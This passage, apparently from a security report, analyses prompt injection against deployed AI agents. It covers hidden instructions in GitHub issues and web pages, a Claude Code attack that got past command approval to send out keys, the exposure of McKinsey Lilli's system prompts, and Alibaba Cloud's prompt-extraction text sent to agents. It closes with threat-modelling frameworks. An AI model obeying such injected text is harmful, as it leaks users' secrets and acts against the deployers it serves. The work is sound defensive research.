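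However, least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's task depends on what its user asks for and may change as the work goes on, so a person or program must turn each vague request into a precise list of permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open research problem, but otherwise recommends well-established security methods.

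### Why ordinary controls miss these attacks

Access controls usually check whether an account may perform an action. When a hostile email makes a company's AI assistant send a contract to an outside address, the request comes from the assistant's account. That account has permission to read the contract and send email, so the request passes the mail system's check.

In one of the eleven attacks, hidden text in a code file made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, read secret keys on a developer's computer and send them to an outside server. Anthropic had required human approval for many commands that could contact unknown servers, but the attack got around this precaution by using a common network-testing command that Anthropic had allowed to run without approval.

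Zhu and colleagues compared attacks on generative AI to social engineering, in which an attacker deceives people, for example with phishing messages, rather than breaking software. The comparison explains why filtering for bad phrases does so little, since an attacker can keep rewording or translating a message. It is also somewhat reassuring, because companies have long managed the risk that employees will be fooled by limiting what one person can do and requiring a second person to approve large payments.

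But a model differs from an employee in ways that can help an attacker. A finance clerk who receives an odd request from the director can check with the director in person, which a model cannot do. A model may also read white text on a white page, which the clerk can't see. Ye and colleagues found that when hostile text imitated a style the models trusted, an absurd justification worked about as often as a plausible one (60% against 63%). Few clerks would treat the two alike. An attacker can also rehearse on a rented copy of the same model without anyone at the target company noticing. After an incident, a company that rents its model cannot retrain it as it could retrain its staff.

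So the conclusion holds for controls as companies commonly use them, but some conventional controls can help. If the pump manufacturer's email function could send only to colleagues, it could not send a contract directly to a stranger, even if a hostile email had completely misled the model. Browsers already restrict code from unfamiliar sources in a similar way. But a browser can usually identify which web address a script came from, while the software around an agent often cannot identify which passage in the context led to an action. Many agents are also supposed to follow instructions they encounter while working, such as those in tool descriptions and add-ons.

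### The McKinsey case

Lilli is an internal AI assistant that McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees. In March 2026, CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, reported that its AI agent had gained full read and write access to Lilli's production database within two hours. The agent exploited an old weakness and did not trick a model.

According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found 22 points where Lilli's software accepted requests without a login. One of them recorded searches in the database. The software used parameterised queries for the values in each request but pasted the field names directly into the SQL command, where the agent injected its own SQL. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that parameterised queries, the standard fix for SQL injection, protect values but not table and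 column names, which programmers must protect by other means.

The same database held Lilli's system prompts. CodeWall wrote that an attacker "could have rewritten those prompts" with a single command. The changes could have removed safety rules or inserted bad advice into answers for thousands of consultants. CodeWall did not claim to have altered a prompt, and it reported no test of how Lilli would have behaved with altered prompts.

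The best-supported fact is that the vulnerability existed. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms this and says the firm fixed the flaw within hours. The statement does not describe it or mention system prompts. It also says an investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data.

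CodeWall's figures are much less certain. It listed 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts as accessible. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, Kiledjian (2026), an independent security analyst, found the method plausible but the scale unproven. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and the figures might be row counts rather than records the agent retrieved. Kiledjian distinguishes between data an attacker could reach, data somebody accessed and data somebody took. CodeWall's figures cover the first and McKinsey's statement covers the second, so both could be accurate. He also doubted CodeWall's claim that altering a prompt leaves no log trail, because that depends on how a company monitors its database.

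CodeWall had a commercial reason to make the story dramatic, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* called the hack "a calling card". But CodeWall's founder told The Stack, a technology news site, that McKinsey's security team had proofread and amended the post before publication. If so, McKinsey had a chance to correct the technical account.

Kiledjian and D'Angelo both rightly regard the incident as an ordinary application security failure with consequences specific to AI. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have been no safer, because altered system prompts would have reached it as genuine instructions from the deployer. But the possible damage was different from that of an ordinary database breach. Changing how a conventional program behaves usually means changing its code, which many companies review before release.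 According to CodeWall, an attacker could have changed how McKinsey's AI system behaved by editing a few rows of text.

### New entry points and old weaknesses

The new part of the attack surface is any place where ordinary prose from an outsider can reach a model that can take actions. Companies already received emails, web pages and files from outsiders, but the software that handled them did not follow instructions written in them. Defenders also have to set permissions for a program whose task changes with every request and trace its actions back to the text that caused them, and both problems are largely new.

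Excessive access, missing logins and unguarded routes out of a network are old weaknesses. A model makes them more dangerous because someone with no technical skill may now be able to exploit them by writing a sentence. Stored system prompts are a new target, but the flaw that gave access to them at McKinsey was of a type that dates from the 1990s.

The pump manufacturer has both kinds of problem. If its assistant can email any address, that is an old mistake, and an administrator could fix it with a list of permitted recipients. No comparable setting stops the model from following instructions in a supplier's email, and the NCSC advises companies to beware of any product that claims to provide one.

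## Who carries out these attacks and why

An attacker's position determines how they can get text into a model's context, and their motive determines what the system must be able to do for the attack to succeed. For example, an attacker who wants a shop's customer list needs a system that can read the list and send it somewhere, but one who wants a flattering review needs only a system that writes summaries.

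Much of the evidence about real attackers comes from two studies. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents*, searched about 145 million items on GitHub. Both teams found text that people had published for AI systems to read, but neither measured how often deployed systems followed it, so they counted only attempts.

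### Four positions

To attack a system, a user needs only the access that the deployer gives every user, which may be a public chat window. Real cases date back to the recruitment bot of 2022. Nakibly and Babo found a more elaborate attempt on a small game bot on Discord, a chat service. Players could suggest features, which the bot posted on GitHub, and the bot's owner had a coding agent build them. One player asked for a new command and added, in text that GitHub doesn't display, that the command should secretly award that player a million points whenever anybody used it. The player needed no special access or technical skill.

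An outsider needs a way to put text where the system will later read it, such as a website, a free GitHub account or an email to the sales department, but doesn't need an account with the deployer. Both studies document real attempts by outsiders, though most of the text they found was not an attempt to steal anything.

A supplier provides a tool, data service or software that the deployer has connected, so it already has a route into the context. The seal company that emails the pump manufacturer is only an outside author, but it would become a supplier in this sense if the manufacturer connected its assistant to the seal company's ordering system. At least one large supplier, Alibaba Cloud, has admitted sending prompts to its customers' agents, and criminals have broken into suppliers' software to gain the same access.

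An insider works for the deployer and can edit its documents, its stored memory or its system prompt. Often this takes no special permission, since many employees can add a file to a shared folder. Neither study identifies a clear case of an insider attack, so for now the concern rests on what insiders could do with their access. On GitHub, 30 of the 43 attacks came from accounts other than the project owner's, and in 29 of those cases the account had no association with the project. But a search of public text would not find a note in a company's private folder, and an employee with a grudge often has simpler ways to do damage.

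### Seven motives

| Motive | What the target system must be able to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Read something valuable and send it out | Real attempts: 19 attacks on GitHub tried to steal an agent's secrets (Nakibly and Babo) |
| Fraud | Spend money, approve something or sway a buyer | Real attempts, including hidden text that told visitors' agents to buy a digital token (Nakibly and Babo) |
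| Espionage | Read confidential material | Researchers have demonstrated suitable methods; evidence of real use against deployers is thin |
| Reputation | Summarise, rank or recommend | Real attempts: 1,521 on the web (Khodayari and colleagues) |
| Self-protection | Read a page or a tool's output | Thousands of real cases on the web, and Alibaba Cloud's admission |
| Curiosity | Respond to a message | Real and successful since 2022 |
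| Research | Whatever the researcher wants to test | Real, but often hard to tell from theft |

These motives overlap, and the wording of an attack seldom proves the attacker's motive. A researcher who wants to show that an agent will leak a password may write the same text as a thief who wants to steal it.

### The web study

Khodayari and colleagues used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which covered 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Their software searched each page, including the parts that a browser doesn't display, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Many told a model, in varying words, to disregard its earlier instructions. An article about prompt injection may contain the same phrases, so two reviewers checked the matches, sorting near-identical ones into groups. The team also looked for examples through Censys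 and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines.

Of 31,206 matches, the reviewers confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Common Crawl, the only one of the three sources suited to estimating how common injections are, supplied 12,075 of the injections. These were on 285 hosts and amount to about ten injections per million addresses.

Site operators placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had posted on a platform, such as job adverts and marketplace listings. Only 220 injections, or 1.8%, were in users' comments. More than half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. An operator can set a header once and the server will add it to every page.

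The team inferred motives from the wording and could give an injection more than one label. They judged that 8,894 injections were meant to disrupt AI systems, nearly all by asking for useless output such as random numbers. They labeled 4,093 as attempts to keep personal information or copyrighted work from being reused, and 3,096 as attempts to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. The 1,521 injections meant to influence reputation included demands for praise or citation, and 48 of them promoted job applicants. Only 13 injections, on ten hosts, were attempts to obtain a system prompt or other secrets. Another 2,632 were clearly meant to override the model's task, but the reviewers could not identify why.

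The study classes disruption as offensive, which probably makes the web look more hostile than it is. Scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, were among the main targets, and a website operator who gets a scraper to return random numbers may only want it to go away. Such text is still an indirect prompt injection under the test of authority, because the operator has no authority to change the scraper's task. But in 157 cases, the disruptive text contained something more harmful, like a command to delete files or a database.

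The totals are also a poor guide to how many people have each motive. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and two hosts published all 1,463 copies of a template that asked for a story. Joke prompts from a couple of operators can therefore outnumber all the attempted data thefts in the study.

Many of these injections had been online for a long time. Of the pages the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then.

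To test whether the injections could work, the researchers chose 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. Models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received only the page's plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that an instruction was invisible to human readers, so the instruction looks like part of the article.

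Models rarely followed the injection when they received the page's full code, partly because many pages were too long for them. The raw server response had the lowest attack success rate (0.2%), but 25.8% of runs with it ended in an error. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

The test measured only summaries. An agent with tools might be easier or harder to mislead, and the researchers did not check whether a manipulated summary would lead to a harmful action.

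### The GitHub study

On GitHub, programmers report problems in "issues" and propose changes to a project's code in "pull requests". Anyone with a free account can open an issue on most public projects. Many projects now use AI agents to sort these issues and review proposed changes, and some of those agents hold access tokens that let them alter the project.

GitHub also lets people include HTML comments, which are notes in the raw text that the website doesn't display. A maintainer (someone who looks after the project) may see an ordinary bug report while the project's agent receives the same report plus a paragraph of instructions. Nakibly and Babo searched for this hidden text rather than particular phrases.

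The researchers examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, including every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026. After software removed routine markers, about 4.9 million still contained hidden text. Two language models narrowed these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI system. But GitHub copies a project's standard form, including any hidden guidance, into each new issue or pull request, so the person filling in the form can appear to have hidden the text. The researchers compared the remaining items with old versions of each project's forms and found that 60% contained no hidden text other than the form's.

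They reviewed the other 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281, or about 16 per million items searched. They counted text as an attack, regardless of who wrote it, if it tried to make another party's agent act against that party.

| Use of the hidden text | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A project coordinating its own agents | 1,519 | 67% | One agent claims a task so that others leave it alone |
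| Steering what somebody's AI writes | 374 | 16% | A request that an AI reviewer respond in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 15% | A rule against editing a section reserved for people |
| Attack | 43 | 2% | An order to send an agent's secrets to an outside server |

The researchers also checked the introductory pages, called READMEs, of the two million most popular projects. They found text aimed at AI in 107 of them, including four attacks. The four attacks used two distinct texts. One, added by the project's lead developer, was an instruction for any AI agent reading the page to buy a digital token.

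Nineteen of the 43 attacks were attempts to steal secrets such as access tokens. In July 2026, for example, somebody reported a plausible bug in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The report contained hidden instructions for the project's duplicate-finding agent to copy the project's access token to a place where a later step might expose it.

Another 16 tried to get an agent to do a side job. One account made 11 of these attempts by posting the same bait in 11 of its own projects. Any agent that took the advertised task was supposed to follow the account and give its projects stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The remaining eight tried to forge an agent's decision. In one, the attacker used a fake internal note to try to convince a Microsoft project's sorting agent that the issue had already passed review.

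With so few attacks, one busy account has a large effect on the totals. Still, the attackers did not pick their targets at random. More than half of the attacks addressed the specific kind of agent that the project ran, and 19 targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had presumably read the project's published configuration.

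It is much less clear who these people were. Among the accounts that still existed, the median age at the time of the attack was 2.8 years, so most had not been opened just for the attack. Six attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack has worked. Nakibly and Babo excluded harmless tests that identified themselves as tests, but they counted these six because the same services can receive real secrets. This is sensible from the target's point of view, since a project whose token has leaked cannot know that the recipient is honest. However, some of the people counted as attackers were probably researchers hoping for a reward.

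The count of 43 could be too low for a different reason. A few texts classed as "steering" told agents to add a project's advertising to files the agents created, in one case while working on other people's projects. The developer using the agent had not agreed to advertise anything, so these texts are also attacks by the test of authority.

On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online unchanged, some in issues that maintainers had closed. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text. Only one targeted project had deleted the attack against it. The other seven deleted attacks were bait, and the account's owner had removed them.

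The total rate of hidden text addressed to AI more than doubled between June and September, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and pull requests. The increase came mainly from projects coordinating their own agents, while attacks fell from 15 in June, 11 of them posted by the bait account, to four in September. The projects' hidden notes may give attackers an opening later. Ten projects used them to record approvals or skipped checks, and anyone able to comment could type a similar note. The researchers did not test whether the software checks who wrote a note, which determines whether an agent would accept a forgery. They found no attack that copied a project's real notes.

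They replayed the 43 attacks against five recent models, using tools that recorded each requested action without carrying it out. Four models never complied. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, complied with eight attacks (19%), including four of the eight forged decisions. A cheap, fast model is the natural choice for a job like reading every new issue. Some of the resistance also made a model less useful, since Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items. With the HTML comments removed, no model complied with an attack. They tested each model only once per item, under instructions that approximated those of the real projects.

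### What each search misses

Keyword search finds familiar wording, whether or not the writer means harm. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub data for 3,721 phrases. After they removed text from project owners and AI review tools, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false alarms. Many came from people discussing or testing prompt injection, and others were ordinary English that happened to match.

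It also misses attacks that avoid the usual phrases or use a language the list doesn't cover. The Discord player only described a feature. A forged tool result, like those Choi and colleagues tested, may contain no instruction at all.

Hidden-text search doesn't depend on wording, but it misses anything an attacker writes in plain view. It would not count an instruction in an issue's title, in program code, or in the files that tell coding agents how to behave. The GitHub study also relied on language models to discard most of the hidden text. Of the 43 confirmed attacks, 11 had reached the human reviewers with the wrong label, so the models may well have discarded other attacks. The study's coverage of comments was also limited, because the archive that supplied them held only about 2% of GitHub's new issues by August 2026.

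Neither method covers images, and neither team could search private text such as emails, uploaded CVs, support chats and internal company documents, where much of the risk to an ordinary deployer lies. A hostile website can also show a malicious page to an AI agent and a harmless one to an archive's crawler, and Khodayari and colleagues note that their method would not detect this.

The two overall rates are not worth comparing, although they look similar. Nakibly and Babo compare their rate of 16 per million on GitHub with about 13 per million for the web. The web figure includes injections from Censys and Shodan, which Khodayari and colleagues had left out of their estimate of prevalence, and two-thirds of the GitHub figure consists of projects' instructions to their own agents. Attacks alone came to about one in 3.3 million GitHub items. The web study has no equivalent figure because Khodayari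 and colleagues classified text by its apparent purpose, not by whose interests it harmed.

### Criminals and spies

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that spies had used its model, Claude, to attack other organisations. The spies were users misusing a developer's model, and their targets would have been no safer if the targets had never deployed any AI. Anthropic could respond by closing accounts and improving its safety training, but the targets needed ordinary security against intruders.

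The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* makes the same distinction between AI as a tool and AI as a target. Under the first, it describes a group, UNC2814, that told Google's Gemini model to act as a security expert and then used it to look for flaws in internet routers. Google calls this a simple form of prompt injection. In this report's terms, it is a jailbreak of the developer's model, and the people at risk were the routers' owners.

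The classification doesn't change when the AI acts more independently. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a criminal who broke into a company's cloud account and used AI agents there to steal thousands of other organisations' login credentials in under six hours. According to *Google威脅情報報告*, a report by the Hong Kong news outlet am730, Google in November described the first system it had seen turn security patches into working attacks with no human involvement. In both cases, the AI was doing what its operator wanted.

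Evidence that organised groups attack other people's AI systems took longer to appear. As of February 2026, Google (2026) had seen no direct attacks on leading models or generative AI products by "advanced persistent threat" groups, which are skilled and patient hackers who often work for states. But it had often seen private companies try to extract the workings of its models, which threatens developers more than the companies that deploy the models.

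By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting attacks on the software around models. Attackers had distributed malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer. A criminal group called TeamPCP had compromised LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects applications to models from different developers, and stolen credentials from the companies that ran it. The group then made money from the credentials through ransomware and extortion gangs. These were mostly conventional supply-chain attacks, in which a criminal tampers with software the victim already trusts, and they relied on malicious code rather than on misleading a model.

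Google's September report describes criminals using prompts in their attacks. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that TeamPCP put malicious prompts in its malware to run commands covertly, and altered the descriptions of open-source software packages so that AI assistants would recommend malicious ones to programmers. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen*, a German account of the same report, describes malware called DUSTMAKER that hid in the folders of coding assistants and other programming tools, and used prompt injection to make the assistants run commands in the background. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) adds that attackers were targeting security tools that rely on language models.

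TeamPCP shows how an attacker can move from an outsider's position to a supplier's. It got into some projects by proposing malicious changes, as any outsider on GitHub can, and could then reach every company that used those projects' software.

There is less evidence of attacks by states. In its November report, Google linked North Korea to activity that targeted cryptocurrency companies and tried to manipulate the configuration of coding assistants, according to am730. But those targets suggest theft at least as much as spying, and am730 does not report whether the manipulation worked. A state would have obvious uses for an agent that can read a ministry's email, and researchers have shown that this kind of attack is possible, but neither point is evidence that a state has carried one out.

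Google's reports are useful because they draw on real break-ins that its subsidiary Mandiant investigated, as well as on misuse of Gemini. However, they describe selected cases and don't show how common such cases are. Google also sells security services, so it has some interest in the threat looking serious.

### When the supplier sends the prompt

On 1 December 2026, a developer posting as ZengLeiPro reported that his AI agent had been using the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud computing company, for routine queries about storage, databases and bills. After about an hour, he said, some queries stopped returning data and instead returned a long block of English text addressed to the agent.

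The text contained requests for the computer's login name, the user's email address from Git (a program for tracking changes to code) and the computer's public internet address. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the requests also included the agent and model in use and the agent's task, instructions and available tools. The cloud queries required none of this information. Because the requests covered the agent's instructions as well as personal data, the text was an attempt at prompt extraction through indirect injection.

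To rule out a tampered tool or an intercepted connection, ZengLeiPro repeated the queries with a separate program, which confirmed that the responses carried a valid security certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own service. The strange text appeared only when a request included the exact string that identified the official tool. When he changed the version number in that string, the service returned to normal, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入*. These checks came from one person's computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the problem.

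The next day, Alibaba Cloud confirmed that its service had sent the prompt. It said that a high rate of requests from an AI agent had triggered a defence against automated abuse, and that it would have used the information only for security. It promised to stop sending such countermeasures as prompts, and to take them in future only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use.

ZengLeiPro also received the prompt after a single request, which doesn't quite fit the company's explanation, although his earlier hour of heavy use might have left his account or connection flagged. He sent none of the requested information, and The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone else's agent had sent any. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

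Alibaba Cloud's stated motive was self-protection, as it was for many of the site operators in the web study. A cloud company may limit or refuse suspicious requests or ask a customer to explain them, but it has no authority to tell the customer's agent to collect personal data from the customer's computer. Alibaba Cloud addressed its request to the agent instead of the user, who might never have seen it if the agent had complied.

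A Chinese government-affiliated security database warned that another supplier's tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to the company without their consent, CBS News reported in *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. An Anthropic engineer described the feature as an experiment to prevent unauthorised resale and distillation, in which a rival trains a model to imitate Claude, and said the company was removing it. Users had a similar reason to complain, but this was not a prompt attack, because the reported mechanism was code in Anthropic's own program and did not depend on manipulating a model.

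The Alibaba Cloud case is awkward for deployers because the source would have passed all the usual checks. The tool was official, the connection was secure, and the customer had chosen the company at the other end. If the pump manufacturer's assistant treats everything its cloud provider returns as trustworthy, it has no basis for flagging a request like this one.

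## How to model the threat to a deployed system

A threat model is a written account of what an organisation wants to protect, who might attack it, and what the attacker knows, wants and can do. For a small system it might fill two pages. Many companies seem not to write one. Drawing on conversations with security teams, Leath and Huang (2026) complain in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that agents are already in production without threat models.

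Suppose the pump manufacturer invites bids for a three-year contract to supply seals. Six companies upload their documents to its purchasing website, and an agent compares them for a buyer, who picks the winner. The firm could build the agent in three ways:

1. It reads only the submitted bids and writes a report that ranks them.
2. It also searches the contract archive, so that it can compare each offer with what the firm pays now.
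3. It can also send email and change supplier records, so that it can chase missing documents and keep the bidders' details up to date.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by how much access the attacker needs, how much the victim's system can do on its own, and how far the harm can spread. In all three configurations, a bidder needs only the ability to upload a document, but what the system can do on its own and the possible harm increase from one to the next.

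### The elements of a threat model

Assets are anything the firm would not want to lose or have altered. The bids are an obvious asset, since each bidder would like to see the others' prices. The ranking is easier to overlook because nobody can steal it, but a bidder who can change it may win the contract. The second configuration adds the firm's current prices and discounts. The third adds suppliers' bank details and the trust people place in an email from the firm's own address.

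Entry points are the places where an attacker can put content into the system. At first the only one is the upload page, though an uploaded file may contain visible text, hidden text and images. The archive adds more, because suppliers drafted many of its contracts and employees can file new documents there. The third configuration adds the notes suppliers write in their own records, and bidders' replies if the agent reads them. For each entry point, the firm should record who can write the content, which is often someone other than the person in charge of the folder.

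The next step is to identify the trust boundaries. Every bid crosses one when it moves from the website into the agent's context. There should be another between the bids, because six rivals' documents share one context and no software stops one bidder's text from affecting how the model treats the other five. The agent's output also crosses a boundary when the buyer relies on the report or the records system accepts a change. Since the Alibaba Cloud case, responses from the firm's own cloud provider should also be treated as crossing a trust boundary.

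Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A black-box attacker sees only what the system returns, a white-box attacker can inspect the model's internals, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. An ordinary bidder knows even less than the usual black-box attacker, because the report goes to the buyer and the bidder learns only who won. But the published tender explains how the firm will score the bids, and a former employee may remember the system prompt. It is safer to assume that the attacker has read the prompt, because the firm would probably never find out if somebody had.

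The severity of a threat depends partly on how much access the attacker needs. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rates threats to language-model systems with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard formula for severity. Token wasting, which runs up the deployer's bill by making a model process needless text, scored higher in a scenario where the attacker needed no privileges than in the paper's general list, where the attacker needed high privileges. Anyone who can register as a bidder can reach the pump manufacturer's agent, so token wasting should score towards the high end there.

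The number of attempts matters because models don't respond the same way every time. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 482. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2024, somebody posing as an administrator got Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000 on the 482nd attempt.

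Real attempts are seldom independent. Repeating a failed message may achieve nothing, while an attacker who sees each result and adjusts can succeed much more often than the formula predicts. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper that Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) summarises, gave one of its automated attackers 32 sessions of five rounds each to learn from the defended system's output. A bidder may get one upload per tender and wait weeks for a result that reveals little, while a stranger using a public chat window might get hundreds of tries in an afternoon.

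Indirect attacks make an attacker's attempts harder to count because, as Brodt and colleagues point out, one hostile document can affect every user whose application retrieves it. If twenty buyers open the same file through their assistants, the attacker has had twenty attempts after preparing only one document.

Goals should be specific enough to test, and "harm the company" is too vague. A bidder who wants to win needs only to influence the ranking, one who wants rivals' prices needs a way to extract them, and a criminal who wants the next seal payment needs the agent to change a bank account number. The same hostile document could be used to attempt all three, but each attempt fails if the agent lacks the necessary access.

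The last element, the permissions an attack could borrow, is therefore the most useful to a deployer. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. It advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for. In the second configuration, a hostile bid could turn the agent into a confused deputy that searches the archive on behalf of a bidder who has no right to see it.

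The firm should record what each tool can read, what it can change and where it can send data. An administrator can look up these permissions, whereas the firm can only guess at an attacker's skill and patience.

### What STRIDE, ATLAS and MAESTRO add

STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg introduced at Microsoft, is a checklist of six threats. *Spoofing* violates authentication, *tampering* violates integrity, *information disclosure* violates confidentiality, *denial of service* violates availability and *elevation of privilege* violates authorisation. The sixth, *repudiation*, means someone can deny having done something. Analysts usually draw a diagram of how data moves through a system and apply the checklist to each part. According to *ThreatForest* (2026), drawing tools such as OWASP's Threat Dragon suggest standard STRIDE threats wherever data crosses a trust boundary.

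The checklist works quite well for the bid agent. A bid could imitate a note from the purchasing department (spoofing), change the ranking (tampering) or make the agent skip a rival (denial of service). It could also expose prices (information disclosure), use the agent's access to the archive (elevation of privilege) or trigger an email that nobody can trace back to it (repudiation). *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes a similar exercise for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, in which 38 threats fitted into the six STRIDE categories.

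STRIDE is much weaker at explaining how these things happen. On the diagram, the arrow from the website to the agent carries data, and the checklist gives an analyst no reason to suspect that the agent could follow that data as an instruction. *MCPThreatHive* argues that STRIDE and ATLAS both describe predictable systems and concrete actions, such as opening a file, but not attempts to influence a model's reasoning. *TRACE* (2026) adds that the STRIDE categories leave out who the actor is and whether anyone authorised the action, which matters when the agent's own account sends the stolen contract. STRIDE also doesn't rank threats, and a complicated diagram can produce more of them than a team has time to read.

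MITRE ATLAS helps more with the mechanism, because its catalogue of techniques includes prompt injection. It also gives the manufacturer standard names for comparing its incidents with those of others. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls ATLAS one of the most comprehensive catalogues of its type, but says that it relies on attacks already documented, has incomplete coverage of images, audio and the coordination of agents, and does not prescribe controls. *ATAG* (2025) likewise finds it short on applications with several agents, and *CORTEX* (2025) cites the criticism that it neither sets priorities nor scores impact. A team that used ATLAS alone could name the technique in the hostile bid but could not tell whether it was a greater risk than a stolen laptop.

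The Cloud Security Alliance's framework, MAESTRO, is specifically for agents. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) divides an agent system into seven layers: the model, its data, the software framework, the infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of users and other agents. A team breaks its system into these layers, lists the threats to each, and looks for threats that cross layers. It then rates likelihood and impact, plans its controls, puts them in place and keeps monitoring. The search across layers is probably the most valuable step. A hostile bid arrives in the data layer, misleads the model and causes it to misuse a tool, and different teams may look after the data, the model and the tool.

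Huang's lists of threats for the seven layers do not name prompt injection, though they include related threats such as tool misuse and goal manipulation. The term appears only later, in an example where someone gets a conversational agent past its safety filters, which is a jailbreak. A purchasing team could work through all seven layers and worry about infected software packages without considering that a bid might contain a malicious instruction. The framework may have improved since. Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for peer review in June, has ten layers in three domains.

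Most of these critics were introducing their own frameworks or tools, so they had some reason to emphasize the gaps in others. Still, their complaints are consistent with each other, and the bid agent example supports the main one. STRIDE is good for listing outcomes, ATLAS for naming methods and MAESTRO for finding neglected parts of a system, but a purchasing manager could not quickly use any of them to decide whether to turn on the email function.

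### Willison's three-part test

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed a test short enough to apply in a meeting. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

Anyone who supplies content may be able to direct the agent, which can read the secrets and send them out. An attack tree, which breaks a goal into steps joined by "and" or "or", shows this logic more clearly. To learn a rival's price, a bidder could bribe the buyer, *or* could get text into the agent's context *and* have the agent read the rival's bid *and* get the price out. Preventing any one of the last three steps blocks that branch but still leaves the bribe.

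The test can be applied without estimating how often the model will resist an attack. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. Willison (2025) repeated in September that the only reliable prevention is to remove one of the three properties, and that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. His original post lists 17 cases in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. The vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data out.

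It is hard to find every route by which data can leave a system. These routes include image links, web requests and links that the agent shows the user to click. Brodt and colleagues describe an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce that could have sent customer data to a web domain on the approved list. The domain's registration had expired, so anyone could have bought it for $5.

The bids are both private data and untrusted content, so the first configuration has two of the three properties. The second has the same two, with more private data. Both pass the test as long as the program displaying the report doesn't load outside images or offer links. The third fails because it can send email.

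Now suppose the firm removes the email function and closes every other way for data to leave, but still lets the agent change supplier records. The agent passes the test. A hostile bid then gets it to replace the current seal supplier's bank account number with a criminal's, and the next payment goes to the criminal even though no data has left the company. Willison wrote in November 2025 that his test covers only data theft and that attacks on agents with tools can do worse.

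### Meta's Rule of Two

He was welcoming Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which changes the third property to cover harmful actions. Under this rule, an agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

"Change state" here means altering anything outside the conversation, such as a record or a file. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should work under supervision, which usually means that a person approves its actions.

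Meta took the idea partly from Willison's test and partly from a rule for programmers working on Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates that rule to 2019. It allows code to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Both rules are designed on the assumption that hostile input will arrive and something will go wrong, and they are meant to keep the failure where it can't do the worst damage.

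Meta explains the reasoning with an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox. The attack works only if the assistant reads untrusted mail (A), has access to private data (B), and can send mail to the attacker (C). If the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, the message never reaches it. In a test environment without real data, the message arrives, but there is no private data to steal. If a person must approve each draft, or the assistant can write only to trusted recipients, the attacker doesn't receive the mail.

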